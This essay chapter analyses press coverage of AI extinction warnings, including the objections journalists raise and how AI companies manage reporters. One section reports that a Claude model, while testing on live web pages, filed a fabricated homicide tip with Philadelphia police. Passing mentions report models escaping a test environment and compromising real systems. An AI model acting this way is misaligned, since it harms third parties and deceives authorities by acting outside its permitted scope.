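Coverage of nuclear power used the frames most similar to those in AI coverage. Warnings about losing control of AI fit the "runaway" frame, and complaints about unaccountable technology companies fit the "public accountability" frame. Supporters of AI development cite competition with China much as supporters of reactors cited energy independence. The evidence is less similar. Three Mile Island was a physical accident that investigators could examine, and most nuclear experts thought the technology acceptably safe.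 AI experts are divided about the worst danger, and the incidents so far are indirect evidence about it.

The grey goo warning resembles warnings about AI because the feared machine did not exist and one vivid phrase came to stand for a whole field of concern, so a safety organisation might reasonably worry about sharing Drexler's fate. But his assemblers were never built, whereas AI systems are in daily use and improving fast, so journalists can test at least some claims about what they do. Drexler was also easier to isolate than the hundreds of scientists and executives who signed the extinction statement.

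Climate change is in one respect the least apt comparison. Boykoff and Boykoff could call balance a bias because they had a scientific consensus to measure it against, and there is no such consensus on extinction from AI. A story that quotes one researcher who fears it and one who finds it implausible may report the field accurately. It could still mislead about narrower questions on which the evidence is better. Entman's point about scattered facts also applies, since a dissenting quotation in the twelfth paragraph does little to counter a frame set by the headline. Y2K is the poorest match overall, because its engineers knew the defect, the remedy and the date.

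None of these cases involved industry leaders warning that their own product might kill everyone while they were still building it. The nearest parallel is the Manhattan Project, whose veterans founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. When the Columbia Journalism Review raised the parallel in 2023, the *Bulletin*'s editor saw no inconsistency between that history and the magazine's article on the AI warnings. Unlike the AI leaders, though, the *Bulletin*'s founders spoke after the bomb existed and had no financial stake in it.

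AI developers' warnings are excellent material for a newsroom. They come from powerful people with inside knowledge, and they seem to go against the speakers' interests, which is normally a reason to believe someone. They also invite reporters to ask why the company carries on if the danger is so great, an obvious question that nobody had to ask a climate scientist.

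## What journalists object to in AI extinction warnings, and the replies

Journalists repeatedly raise six objections to extinction warnings, only some of which concern whether the danger is real. Two are that the warnings lack evidence and that the probabilities in them are guesses. If so, readers have less reason to believe them. Two more are that the people giving the warnings are selling a product or belong to a small movement. Claims from such people deserve extra checking but may still be right. The last two are that the warnings distract from present harms and encourage violence. If they do, people should perhaps word them differently or make fewer of them, even if the warnings are true.

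### Warnings as advertising

In June 2026, the *New York Times* published *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a guest essay by Cal Newport, who teaches computer science at Georgetown University. He accused AI companies of "doom trolling", by which he meant solemnly describing the harm their models will do while acting as if they could not prevent it. His main example was an Anthropic report, "When A.I. Builds Itself", which suggested that AI might be getting closer to designing its own successor and that people might lose control of it. Public reaction centred on a passage that looked like a call for a worldwide pause, but Newport pointed out that Anthropic wanted to slow down only "if it were possible" and expected to carry on for as long as less cautious developers did.

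Newport then argued that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and spend everything they have on making their rivals stop too. If they don't believe them, he argued, they are frightening millions of people for gain. They might want their products to look powerful before they sell shares to the public, or hope to attract engineers from a culture where such fears are common. The investor David Sacks had suggested that Anthropic wanted regulation that would hold back smaller competitors. Newport called it monstrous either to carry on despite believing the warnings or to issue them for gain. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it.

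The dilemma omits a third possibility, that a company may believe both that the danger is real and that quitting would leave the field to more careless developers. Newport rejects this excuse. When American biotechnology companies became worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, he says, they lobbied Congress and international bodies for limits instead of rushing to clone humans before China could. That is a good argument that AI companies are behaving badly, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger. *Dear AI Companies*, published on Newport's website, assured readers that it is possible to build very useful AI products without moving towards catastrophe. He relied on his authority as a computer scientist and did not explain why this was so.

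The Ford comparison also supports his argument less than it seems to, because people who own a truck that might catch fire would want to know. A commenter on his website pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks and worked hard to conceal them. Another replied that hiding a danger and advertising one can both serve to raise a company's value.

It is unclear whether talk of extinction raises a company's value. Most executives at the largest technology companies have played the danger down, although their companies sell a lot of AI. Lennard, who is deeply suspicious of the executives' motives, acknowledged that AI shares fell in the days around the warnings of September 2026. Share prices move for many reasons, but a fall fits poorly with the view that the warnings are meant to attract investors.

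Newport's better example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software bugs. The announcement strengthened Anthropic's reputation for caution. In June the company released a version with safeguards, and Newport asked why it could not have added them in April. This is a fair question about a company's publicity. But Anthropic was describing something the model could already do, and the few outside organisations it had given the model to could check that description, whereas nobody can check an extinction claim in that way.

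After Coxon resigned in September, his colleagues Hubinger and Marks said publicly that they did believe AI could kill everyone. Newport found their replies more shocking than the resignation, and he accused Anthropic in the title of his post of having "just threatened to kill billions of people". The replies make it harder to dismiss the warnings as a sales technique, but they do not show what Anthropic's leaders intend, because sincere researchers can work for a company with cynical publicists.

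### Distraction from present harms

Lennard made her version of the distraction objection just after Altman, Amodei and Musk joined calls to slow AI development. She thought people could waste a lot of time guessing whether the three men meant it. Whatever they believed, she wrote, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing the harm that AI already does. She still cast some doubt on their motives by calling the timing suspicious. The warnings came just as people of different politics were uniting against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

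The journal *Nature* had made the same objection in a 2023 editorial, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk. He argued that good regulation has to deal with both, and that decisions governments make now may limit what they can do later. He accepted that time and money are finite, but thought this was a reason for the two groups of researchers to work together. His reply shows that nobody has to choose between the two concerns, but it leaves open whether people who hear about extinction go on caring as much about everything else.

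Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online survey experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI, a second read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

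Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. The first study asked how capable AI was of causing each one. The researchers came to suspect that this question mixed up two things, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study asked all three questions.

Reading the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes in those ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

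| Rating of AI's present harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |

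Only the May result for impact supports the distraction objection. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. The only clear effect, in February, was in the opposite direction. Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms as well. Participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

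These results are evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers, but they are much weaker evidence about newsrooms and legislatures. Participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas real coverage goes on for months. They could also rate every danger highly, but a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has limited hours. Extinction warnings could therefore displace stories and debates about data centres without making any reader less concerned about data centres. Testing this would require comparing what editors printed and legislators debated before and after a burst of warnings.

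In a press release from the University of Zurich, where she and Gilardi work, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Lennard's complaint is mostly about what executives and governments do, so the experiments don't address much of it. But they do undermine the common version of the complaint, that thinking about killer machines makes the public forget about biased software.

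### Missing evidence

A critic can also ask why anyone should think the danger exists. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examined two publications from that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He traced their three-step argument, from rapid self-improvement to superhuman intelligence to lethal aims, back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and Bostrom in 2014. The conclusion depends on all three steps, and each concerns a machine that nobody has built.

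This makes the conclusion less certain than any of its steps, but it may still be worrying. If each of the three steps had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be one in eight. To dismiss the danger, a critic has to show that at least one step is very unlikely, which is harder than showing that none is proven.

The first step has also become less speculative since El Louadi finished his paper in November 2025. Anthropic's report on AI that builds itself came out about six months later, and two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment soon after that. The final step remains the hardest to support. Marcus's complaint that AI company staff don't know how a machine would exterminate humanity is reasonable. Yudkowsky usually answers that a novice can't predict a chess champion's moves but can predict that the champion will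 win. The comparison works if a machine could outclass people in the world as thoroughly as a champion outclasses a novice at chess, which sceptics doubt. Chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, while a machine trying to kill everyone would have to deal with factories, armies and a lot of chance events.

Price thinks that critics who ask for proof are using the wrong standard, because the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the booster rockets' seals, had warned six months earlier of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous.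 NASA officials were scornful, and the company's managers overruled their engineers.

Price admits that the cases differ. Boisjoly was predicting the failure of something he had helped to design, and NASA had procedures for hearing him, although they failed. The principle gives institutions a reason to investigate a danger, and perhaps to spend money on it, but it does not make the danger any more likely. A newspaper could accept the whole argument and still report that the evidence is thin. But if Price is right, it could not treat thin evidence as a reason to drop the subject, which is what he thinks *Nature* did when it dismissed "fearmongering narratives".

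The technology journalist Casey Newton replied differently in a December 2024 essay on AI scepticism. He divided critics into those who think AI is fake and useless and those who think it is real and dangerous, and argued that the sceptics were taking comfort from AI systems' mistakes while the systems kept improving. His description of AI's progress has held up. But his argument is a reply to people who doubt that AI is powerful, and does little to address the doubts of those who accept that it is powerful but don't expect it to kill everyone.

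### Where the probabilities come from

Price's principle requires some idea of how improbable the disaster is, and many journalists distrust the available figures. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered in September 2026 that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". The estimates included 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far more. Nobody can check these figures against thousands of earlier forecasts, as a weather forecaster can with a 10 per cent chance of rain. Each estimate reflects how worried one person is, but a headline can make it look like a measurement.

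Tristan Harris, a campaigner against the harms of social media who had turned to AI, claimed that half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* recounts that the technology reporter Kara Swisher questioned this claim in 2023. She was right to, because it implies a median of 10 per cent, whereas Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave 5 per cent. Such figures depend on who answers and how the question describes the bad outcome, so reporters who put them side by side are often comparing different things. Hubinger's estimate, for example, was for the death of all humans within ten years, while the 5 per cent median was for "outcomes such as human extinction".

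Ball describes Hinton's interview on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026. Hinton told the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and she replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She did not ask how he would arrive at such a figure or what would make him lower it, though those questions would have been more useful.

Price replies that rough probabilities are normal in managing risk. Someone who must decide whether to act has to use whatever estimates exist, because doing nothing is also a decision. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about one in 100. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, so the engineers' rough estimate was far closer to the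 actual rate than the managers' target. But the engineers could examine real hardware and compare it with earlier rockets. An AI researcher's estimate also depends on future inventions and on what governments and rival companies will do, and the researcher may know no more about those than a good political reporter does.

Price also considers what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, anyone could block anything by describing a large enough disaster. He thinks the objection is reasonable but irrelevant here, because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply won't persuade anyone who thinks the claimed probabilities are made up. To rely on them, Price needs independent grounds for trusting the people who supply them, and he does say that any practical answer must depend on their expertise.

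### A closed movement

Some journalists doubt that expertise. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* reported on students who had become absorbed in the subject. The article, which Price quotes, called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture", and included critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who co-wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, blames the press for bringing such ideas into the mainstream. She has also traced the donors behind many of the groups involved. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she found a British tabloid's headline "Attack of the psycho chatbot" funny, but was less amused when prestigious newspapers took up what she considered the same scaremongering, as in a *New York Times* essay by Harris, his colleague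 Aza Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

Salon (2024) published a harsher version, arguing that nobody had done more than the "AI doomers" to speed up the race to build human-level AI. It said that some of the people who now call it a runaway train had helped to found the companies.

Whether the movement is closed has some bearing on whether its claims are true. Agreement among several hundred people is strong evidence if they reached their conclusion separately, but much weaker if they learned it from the same few books and from each other, however sincere they are. A reporter can reasonably ask people in the movement how they came to their view and whether anyone outside their circle has checked it. It is less reasonable to conclude that they are wrong because they know each other.

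Several of the best-known people giving these warnings came from outside the movement. Price cites Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, as someone far from the fringe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Hinton had backed the September warning. He spent his career on neural networks, not existential risk. Paul Christiano, whom Semafor also named, is a weaker example of independence because he wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016 and was about to join the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit. But he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, and he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of it in the very near term. Members of the movement evidently disagree with each other and sometimes change their minds.

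The history in Salon's article also weakens the charge that the warnings are advertising. If people who feared AI went on to found AI companies, they were afraid before they had anything to sell. Ball tries to reconcile the fear with the advertising by suggesting that Silicon Valley has come to believe a myth it cultivated, of super-smart men whose creations no one else can understand. That may be true of some executives, but on his account the warnings are sincere, so critics still have to address the reasons behind them.

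Ball is more persuasive about the press. He complains that writers devoted many columns to Coxon and Hubinger but hardly questioned where their claims came from, because they assumed that people who make a technology must know best. Training a language model teaches someone useful things about what models can do, but it gives them no special knowledge of how a society would respond to a dangerous one. Price wants institutions to ignore attacks on a warner's character unless they bear "on the credibility of the advice". A reporter who asks which part of a prediction falls within someone's expertise meets that standard.

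### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate but hurting nobody. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Authorities allege that he hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. According to the Associated Press report *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. Its author wrote that someone who was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes" had to lead by example.

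Local prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and attempted arson, as Bloomberg reported in *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), and he also faced federal charges. He pleaded not guilty. At a hearing on 8 July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His public defender said Moreno-Gama was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack.

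Reporters and commentators connected the attack with extinction warnings within days. *Fortune* ran the Associated Press report under a headline that called the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer", a label absent from the report itself. Nolan (2026), in the same magazine, noted that some people online blamed "AI doomers" in general. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures had accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

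RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) granted that questions about AI safety deserve attention, but argued that the apocalyptic framing had itself become dangerous because warnings from company leaders and others now echoed manifestos that justified violence. A more moderate article in Tech Policy Press argued that AI leaders must be open about the risks but should avoid "doomerism". It compared attacks on technology with those of far-right groups that use violence to hasten the end of the existing order.

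One attack is weak evidence that the warnings cause violence. The document suggests that the suspect was thinking about extinction, but millions of people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody. If he was psychotic, he might have fixed on some other cause without the warnings. People have also attacked supporters of AI for reasons unconnected with extinction. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that a few days earlier someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and that a note at the scene read "no data centers". Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, points out that violence against technology is decades old, and warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security problem.

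These replies do not fully answer the objection. A warning that reaches a hundred million people could do serious harm if it drove just one of them to violence, and a survey or experiment would be very unlikely to detect an effect that rare. People who warn about AI risk can take this seriously without withdrawing their claims, for example by condemning violence in advance and telling frightened people what they can lawfully do. But the possibility of violence has no bearing on whether the claims are true, since a correct warning about a lethal product might also inspire somebody to attack the manufacturer.

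The objection applies to company leaders too. Hours after the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses there that his fiancé works at Anthropic, asked who had escalated the rhetoric. Gizmodo pointed out that Altman had signed the extinction statement and had warned that people could use AI to design new pathogens. If such language is dangerous from a campaigner, it is at least as dangerous from the head of OpenAI, who has a far larger audience.

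Campaign groups still received much of the suspicion. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI until it can be proven safe, said that the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its open Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". In a statement quoted by The Verge, PauseAI complained that "a handful of commentators" were using the attack to make the whole AI safety movement look extremist. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that both groups had condemned the attack and denied that he had ever been a member. Her article introduced them as "the anti-AI groups facing questions", and some of *Fortune*'s readers had probably never heard of either.

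## How AI companies and safety groups deal with reporters

PauseAI had good reason to answer reporters after the attack on Altman's home, because many readers would learn about the group only from coverage of the attack. A large AI company is in a stronger position because reporters who cover it every week need interviews, briefings, early information and replies from it. The company can withhold these from reporters whose work it dislikes, while small campaign groups have much less to withhold.

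### What a source can give or withhold

A company that refuses interviews because it expects hostile coverage makes such coverage more likely. An interview lets a reporter ask about things the company would rather not discuss, but without one the reporter has to rely on public statements, documents and people outside the company, who are often its critics or former employees.

Companies also give reporters early copies of documents under embargo, which means the reporters agree not to publish before a set time. The extra hours help them understand a long technical report. But the company chooses who gets the document and when the stories appear, and reporters who aren't allowed to show it to anyone else will struggle to get an independent opinion. The first stories are therefore likely to follow the company's account, and criticism comes later, when fewer people are reading.

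An organisation that replies to a specific allegation can correct a mistake before it is printed. If it doesn't reply, the allegation goes unanswered, as happened in 2023 when the Los Angeles Times asked the Center for AI Safety about its funding and the Center did not immediately answer. Employers can also decide which of their staff may speak publicly. Hubinger and Marks discussed extinction publicly while working at Anthropic, so readers could judge what each was in a position to know. If a company forbids this, reporters have to rely on an approved spokesperson or on anonymous employees who are breaking the rules and may have a grievance.

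### OpenAI and Karen Hao

In 2019 OpenAI let Karen Hao, then a junior reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, spend three days at its office. She described the visit to Cadwalladr (2026) in *'It's not progress, and we can stop it'*. Staff tightly controlled what she saw and whom she met, which she thought normal for a company but odd for a non-profit that promised transparency. She asked two of OpenAI's leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this particular problem. She thought the question was easy, but Brockman paused for about 12 seconds.

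Hao's profile of OpenAI appeared in February 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quoted its main finding, a "misalignment" between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked in private. Hao says OpenAI then blacklisted her from interviewing anyone there. By her account, Altman told staff in an email that the article was bad and would affect fundraising, but that a public fight would only give it more attention.

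Some people who worried about AI risk agreed with some of her criticism. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, one reader found the profile's tone more accusing than its content but called its two main criticisms fairly reasonable. The reader wrote that people will expect a laboratory named OpenAI to be open, and that many of its press releases felt like exaggerated hype. The reader agreed with OpenAI's decision to delay the release of GPT-2, an early language model, but thought that presenting it as too dangerous to release was no way to become "the trusted authority on AI safety".

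Hao kept covering OpenAI after losing what she calls "front-door access". She interviewed more than 250 people for her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She told Mashable that OpenAI had promised for months to cooperate with the book but never did. Before the book came out, Altman posted that the company had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about it, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance, and that some people were "so intent on twisting things". He was using the company's cooperation to tell readers which authors to trust.

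Hao believes that reporters still trade favourable coverage for access very often, because news outlets are short of money and need scoops to win subscribers. That is plausible, but she is a committed critic of these companies, and her own career is a mixed example. She wrote a damaging profile using material from three days of access, then published a damaging book after years without access.

### The New York Times and Slate Star Codex

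Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote the blog Slate Star Codex under his first and middle names. The blog was popular with technology workers and with the rationalists, an online community that overlaps heavily with AI safety. In early 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, began an article about him. Alexander wrote in *Statement on New York Times Article* that the original pitch was about his early warnings of the coronavirus.

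The *Times* planned to print Alexander's real surname. He objected that patients who could read his daily thoughts would have too personal a relationship with him, and that he feared for his safety. In June he deleted the blog and posted a protest that 513,000 people read. Lewis-Kraus (2020) reported in *The New Yorker* that more than 6,000 people signed a petition supporting him within a few days. The signers included Altman, whose company had stopped talking to Hao a few months earlier.

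Alexander quit his job and started blogging again under his full name. Soon afterwards, The New York Times published Metz's article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (2021). The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* separates the complaint that the newspaper had no right to name him from the complaint that the article misrepresented the blog.

Metz defended publishing Alexander's surname in March 2024 to ZMD, a blogger from the same community, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. He said that Alexander was influential, that finding the surname had taken less than five minutes, and that the *Times* leaves out such facts only for a very good reason, such as real danger in a war zone. He said the worry about professional ethics was Alexander's issue and not his. One commenter replied that someone who knew the blog could easily find the surname, but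 that it was harder for a patient who knew the surname to find the blog. This is a strong reply, since Alexander was worried about patients.

The dispute over accuracy centred on one sentence, which said that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Charles Murray, who had suggested that race and intelligence were connected. In the post concerned, Alexander had agreed with Murray that poor people should get a basic income. Metz told ZMD that the sentence was true, that Alexander and his community often discussed race and intelligence, and that a lot of his own reporting had not made it into the story. But readers can judge only what a newspaper prints, and most would have concluded from the sentence that Alexander shared Murray's views on race and intelligence, which the post did not support.

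Alexander believes the *Times* was punishing him for embarrassing it. His evidence is the article's tone and earlier warnings from people he describes as "in the know". Metz said the deletion of the blog, and presumably the uproar that followed, made it "super clear" how influential Alexander was. This could be a more innocent reason why an article about virus warnings became one about influence. The journalist Matthew Yglesias called the article "terrible" in his newsletter, Slow Boring, but thought Alexander's view of it was too conspiratorial, and nothing made public since has shown that Alexander was right.

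Some of Metz's sources stopped talking to him. Aaronson, a computer scientist who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, had described Metz in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* as a reporter he knew and trusted. Days after the article appeared, he changed his mind about continuing to help Metz. He explained in *On standing up sans backbone* that helping him even with a piece on quantum computing would reward bad journalism, though he would still talk to other reporters. A commenter on his blog pointed out that Metz would probably have written about Alexander anyway, and that without friendly sources he would have had to rely more on Alexander's critics.

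The distrust remained three years later. ZMD met Metz at a PauseAI protest in February 2024 and told him that people in the community advised each other not to talk to journalists. Some of them then corrected ZMD, saying that journalists in general were fine but Metz was "unusually hostile and untrustworthy". ZMD and others thought two *New Yorker* articles about the community, one on "AI doomsayers", were much fairer. The comments under the interview were harsher, though one person who had spoken to Metz in 2020 found him merely frustrating. Another feared that ZMD had helped him prepare dishonest attacks on "the entire AI safety scene". Comments from a few people on one forum don't show how common this view was, and none of these people was speaking for a safety organisation.

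### Sam Altman at Hard Fork Live

Kevin Roose and Casey Newton host *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* technology podcast. In June 2025 they invited Altman and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, to a live recording in San Francisco before almost 700 people. The newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time and had asked the court to make the company keep its ChatGPT logs.

Newton wrote in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* that the two executives walked on stage while he and Roose were still introducing the show. Altman soon asked whether they were going to talk about suing OpenAI "because you don’t like user privacy". The hosts said they had no influence over the newspaper's lawyers. Altman pressed them for their personal opinions, which they refused to give. Newton concluded that the executives had come out early to rattle them. That night Altman sent a note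 saying he had taken "the joke" a bit too far.

Newton never got to ask how Altman had changed as a leader, but he thought he had learned more than he usually does from executives' bland talking points. Altman had signed the extinction statement two years before. When Roose asked why he now seemed less keen on regulation, Altman said he had become something close to "jaded" about policymakers' ability to keep up with the technology. PC Gamer mocked the executives' "chest-beating" and compared them to wrestlers. Newton made the same comparison and still found the conversation valuable, so a reporter can ridicule how a company's leaders behave without dismissing what they say.

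Altman returned to the podcast even though both hosts had written critically about OpenAI since his previous appearance, in November 2023. A company that refuses a popular programme gives up a large audience.

### Companies that publish for themselves

A company needs reporters less if it can reach the public directly. OpenAI has a web page about a lawsuit against it, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which it was still updating in October 2026. Readers can open the court filings there, but the commentary is all OpenAI's and accuses the newspaper of "aggressive and unreasonable litigation tactics".

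OpenAI went further on 2 April 2026, when it announced that it had bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live talk show that John Coogan and Jordi Hays had started in October 2024. The show streamed for three hours every weekday to an audience that was small but influential in Silicon Valley. According to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), some people took the news for a late April Fools' joke.

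In a message to staff about OpenAI's acquisition of the tech talk show TBPN, senior executive Fidji Simo promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and called this independence "foundational to their credibility" (OpenAI, 2026). She also wrote that the show would report to Chris Lehane, within the company's strategy department, and that its team would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing. TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* added that the show would wind down its advertising business. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us".

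He may have meant the promise, but the arrangement makes it hard to keep. A show without advertisers depends on its owner for money, and people who also help market a company's products will find it awkward to attack them. Hays described the sale as a move "from commentary to real impact" in how AI reaches people. The best test would compare how TBPN covered safety failures and resignations at OpenAI before and after the sale, and how it covered similar events at rival companies.

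People who make AI risk claims also publish directly to readers. Alexander moved to the newsletter service Substack and, by his own account, "made a lot of money". But his subscribers probably trust him already, so a newsletter is a poor way to reach people who have only read the *Times* article.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. The model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although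 the page did not describe a culprit. The police flagged the message as spam and did not pass it to investigators.

The public learned of this on 9 October, 83 days later, from a report on Anthropic's website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A reporter probably could not have found the story sooner, because the police had the message but presumably could not tell that an AI model had written it, and only Anthropic had the records of its test. Reporters had also depended on the company in July, when Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) relayed its disclosure of earlier incidents.

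Once Anthropic had published its report, journalists could also question the police, and they framed the story differently. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), a plain Associated Press account, attributed the facts to both the authorities and the company. *Fortune* ran the agency's report under a longer headline that quoted the police on "real victims, grieving families". ABC News used an equally plain headline, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026). The technology site Futurism had the sharpest, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). "Furious" is stronger than "unacceptable", but the police had complained, so the headline emphasised a real dispute.

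Anderson also reported that an Anthropic model had submitted forms to a government website that the company did not name. Reporters could ask the Philadelphia police about the false tip, but without the website's name they had nobody to ask about the other forms. They also could not tell whether Anthropic had more such incidents than its rivals or was more willing to admit them. If companies get bad headlines for the incidents they disclose and none for those they hide, they have a reason to disclose less. However, the police were complaining about the delay, so Anthropic might have had better coverage if it had told them sooner.

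### A simple model of the reporter's choice

An illustrative model can show when the fear of losing access should stop a story. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a reporter has a damaging story worth S, counting whatever the reporter values, such as readers, reputation or public service. If the reporter publishes it, there is a probability p that the company will cut off access for good. Access is worth A in each period, and the reporter values each period at a fraction δ, called the discount factor, of the one before. Losing access from the next period onwards then costs

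A(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = A·δ/(1 − δ).

The reporter should publish if the story is worth more than this loss multiplied by its probability:

S > p·A·δ/(1 − δ).

With p = 0.5, A = 1 and δ = 0.9, the sum is 9 and the threshold is 4.5, so the story has to be worth four and a half periods of access. For a reporter with no access to lose, the threshold is zero. Other assumptions give very different results.

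| Situation | p | A | δ | Threshold for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of a permanent ban | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Certain permanent ban | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Even chance of a ban lasting three periods | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.22 |
| Even chance of a permanent ban, reporter cares less about the future | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reporter without access | any | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Hao's 2020 profile is a poor test of the model, because she says she didn't yet understand how access journalism worked and was alarmed when OpenAI cut her off. Her book fits the model better, since by then she had little official access to lose. But OpenAI was suggesting it might cooperate while she worked on the book, and she still wrote a critical one. In the model, a ban also only harms the reporter. Cadwalladr suggested to Hao that the ban was probably the best thing that could have happened to her, and employees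 with complaints may prefer to confide in a reporter their bosses dislike.

The *Hard Fork* hosts kept their access despite critical coverage, which suggests that p is low for reporters with a large audience. Hao thinks the danger is greatest at struggling outlets that need scoops. In the model, needing scoops raises A, which raises the threshold. But an outlet that may close within two years also has less reason to care about future access.

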